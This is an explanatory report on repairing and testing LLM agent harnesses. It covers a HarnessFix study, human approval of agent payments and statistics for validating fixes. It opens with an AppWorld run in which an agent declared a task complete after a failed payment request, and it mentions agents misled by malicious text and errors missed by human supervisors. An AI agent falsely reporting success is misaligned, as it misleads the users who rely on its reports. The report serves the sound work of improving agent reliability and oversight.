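In one run on AppWorld, the set of simulated apps, an agent tried to request a payment without including the required email address. The app rejected the request, but the harness hid the model's mistake by catching the error and recording the step as a success. The agent then declared the task complete, and the harness accepted this because the last step was marked as successful.

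Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Failed Trajectories to Reliable LLM Agents*, use this run to illustrate HarnessFix, a system of LLM agents that repairs another agent's harness:

1. It converts each failed trace into a list of steps, with links that show where information came from and which prompt or piece of code controlled each step.
2. It follows the links back from the failure to the responsible steps and parts of the harness.
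3. It merges similar diagnoses from different runs, because a single failure may be an accident.
4. It picks suitable repairs from a fixed list, such as checking a tool's arguments or limiting retries, and writes a patch that may change only certain files.
5. It runs the patched agent on separate validation tasks and accepts the patch only if the target failure becomes rarer without too many new failures.

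The fix for the payment request has to show the agent the app's error and require evidence that the request exists before the task can end. The invoice agent needs a similar check before it marks an invoice as paid.

The researchers tested the repaired harnesses on tasks that HarnessFix hadn't used. These are the average success rates over three runs with GPT-5 mini.

| Benchmark | Test tasks | Original harness | Repaired harness |
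|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA (general assistance) | 60 | 43.3% | 61.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (bug fixing) | 100 | 45.3% | 57.3% |
| AppWorld (everyday apps) | 90 | 36.7% | 43.0% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command line) | 34 | 17.6% | 26.5% |

Changing only the prompts was much less effective. It raised the GAIA score to 50.6% and the AppWorld score by less than a point. Skipping the regression check in step 5 also lowered every score, and the GAIA score fell to 55.6%.

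The repairs were partly specific to the model they were made for. The GAIA harness repaired for GPT-5 mini raised the scores of four other models by 5.5 to 9.5 points, while repairs made for each of those models raised their scores by 14.5 to 17.7 points. A firm that switches models will therefore probably lose part of the benefit.

The small test sets leave some doubt. On Terminal-Bench, the repaired harness succeeded in 27 of 102 runs and the original in 18, a difference that could easily be chance. The validation set for that benchmark had only 17 tasks, so a patch that broke 5% of all tasks would have a 42% chance of breaking none of those 17.

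Chen, Wang and colleagues report p-values as low as 0.00024 for HarnessFix's advantage. That is the probability of winning 12 out of 12 comparisons by luck, which suggests that they counted three runs on each of four benchmarks as 12 independent comparisons. The three runs on each benchmark test the same patch on the same tasks, so the p-values overstate how certain the gains are. The gains on all four benchmarks are still encouraging.

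Older evidence also suggests that agent systems are harder to repair automatically than other software. *When Agents Fail* (Islam, Ayon et al., 2026) cites a study in which three coding agents resolved 18% to 32% of ordinary software issues but only 0.7% to 3.3% of issues in agent systems. Those were early coding agents, so current ones may do better.

### Asking a person before an irreversible action

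A harness can also pause before a payment and ask a person to approve it. How much this helps depends on what the person sees. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 80 volunteers each approved or refused 12 actions that an agent proposed. Half the actions broke a restriction the user had set. For example, a user allows an agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but the file the agent proposes to send contains the individual invoices.

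| What the request showed | Unsafe actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 s |
| The exact arguments of the tool call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 s |
| The arguments, the user's restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 s |
| The same facts, with the combined effect stated in a sentence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 s |

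Even with the best version, people approved about a quarter of the unsafe actions. That version did an estimated 7.9 percentage points better than the full log, but the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse.

These volunteers knew they were judging an agent, and half the requests were unsafe. A clerk who sees one wrong payment in several thousand will probably be less attentive. Malicious text had also misled the agent into the unsafe actions, so the experiment doesn't measure how well people notice a slip like "Anderson" for "Andersen".

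Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied ordinary mistakes in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*. Employees of a large technology company supervised a web-browsing agent that described each of its steps. When the agent had to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes, ten of the twelve attempts ended with a wrong answer despite the supervision. In a later study with twelve participants, a redesigned interface helped people find errors faster but didn't make their final judgements meaningfully more accurate. When people using the new interface missed an error, they were more confident in the agent than people using the old one.

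People may also stop reading the requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files, and finds that flaws in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the files.

Checking only the finished result doesn't solve this, because the user may then have to diagnose a long run and redo much of it. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) makes this point and recommends weighing the time each check takes against the expected time to find a mistake later and redo the work. A payment to the wrong company may be impossible to reverse, so the user has to check it beforehand.

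Reviewing all 100,000 of the firm's annual payments at 33 seconds each would take about 920 hours. If the clerks refused legitimate payments as often as the volunteers did, they would also hold up about 14,000 of them. If ordinary code selected only the one payment in 200 that goes to a supplier with a near-identical name, the reviews would take less than five hours a year. The harness, not the agent, should supply both names for the review request, which could read "The invoice names Andersen Freight. Supplier S-104 is Anderson Freight."

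### How many runs does a fix need?

After changing something, an engineer will usually rerun the case that failed. If that case failed 20% of the time before the change, it will pass ten times in a row 11% of the time even if the change did nothing. Bringing that probability below 5% takes 14 consecutive passes, or 149 if the case originally failed 2% of the time.

A fix often makes an error rarer without removing it, in which case the engineer has to compare failure rates before and after the fix. This table shows how many runs of each version are needed for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement with a two-sided test at the 5% level.

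| Failure rate before | Failure rate after | Runs of each version |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5% | 76 |
| 20% | 10% | 199 |
| 10% | 5% | 435 |
| 2% | 1% | 2,319 |

Showing that a fix halved a failure rate therefore takes many more runs when the error was already rare. *AgentAssay* (2026), which describes a system for testing agents, puts the cost of a run at $0.01 to $1. The 870 runs needed to show a fall from 10% to 5% would cost about $9 to $870. The system also requires the change to be large enough to matter in practice, because with enough runs even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant.

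These numbers hold only if the runs are independent. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) found no detectable tendency for questions to go wrong together when one model's answers were drawn independently, but the tendency appeared when all the questions in a pass shared a random seed. So an engineer who can set the seed should use a different one for every run. Alternating between the old and new versions also makes sense, because if the old version runs on Monday and the new one on Tuesday, a change at the provider could look like the effect of the fix.

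### Stopping a test early

The engineer doesn't always need to choose the number of runs in advance. *AgentAssay* adapts Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, which stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough. MAKER's voting rule comes from the same idea.

Suppose a saved case used to fail 20% of the time, and the engineer hopes the new rate is 5%. The test keeps a running ratio that measures how much better the results fit 5% than 20%:

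- Start at 1.
- After a pass, multiply by 0.95 / 0.80, or about 1.19.
- After a failure, multiply by 0.05 / 0.20, or 0.25.
- Accept the fix if the ratio reaches 16, and reject it if the ratio falls to 0.21.

The two limits give about a 5% risk of accepting a useless fix and a 20% risk of rejecting one that works. The test accepts the fix after 17 runs if they all pass, and rejects it after two if both fail. Each failure takes about eight passes to offset. On average, the test needs about 20 runs if the fix works and about 10 if nothing has changed, while a fixed-length test with the same risks needs 30.

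If the true rate is now in between, such as 12%, the test may give either result. The engineer also needs a good estimate of the old failure rate, which means running the old version many times. The failure that drew attention to the case shouldn't count towards that estimate, because the engineer would not have saved the case if that run had passed.

An engineer who repeats an ordinary significance test after every run and stops at the first significant result would accept useless fixes much more than 5% of the time. Each test is another chance for random variation to look like an improvement.

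### Which cases to run

Testing a fix takes far fewer runs on saved failures than on random cases. In the earlier example of a rare trigger, one invoice in 2,000 was of a kind that the agent paid incorrectly 30% of the time. Suppose a fix halves that to 15%. Starting from a saved context of this kind, the engineer could detect the improvement with 121 runs of each version. With random invoices, it would take about 314,000 runs of each version, because nearly all of those runs would pass with or without the fix.

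But a fix can work on a saved case and nowhere else, so the engineer also needs to test it on invoices from other suppliers with similar names, and on ordinary invoices to check that it hasn't broken anything. If the fix changes an earlier step, such as the supplier search, the test runs have to start before that step, because the saved context contains the old search result.

Firms usually keep such cases as a regression suite, which they rerun after every change to the software. Requiring every case to pass, as is usual, doesn't work for an agent. If a suite has 50 cases that each pass 98% of the time, at least one will fail in 64% of runs of the suite even when nothing has changed. The firm has to compare failure rates for the agent and require every case to pass only for the parts of the harness that are ordinary code.

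Since correct runs can differ in wording and order, Huo and colleagues recommend testing for properties that should hold in every run rather than for an exact output. For the invoice agent, the money must go to the bank account printed on the invoice, and swapping the two supplier records must not change who gets paid. Passing once doesn't show that the agent will always pass, so these tests need as many runs as any other.
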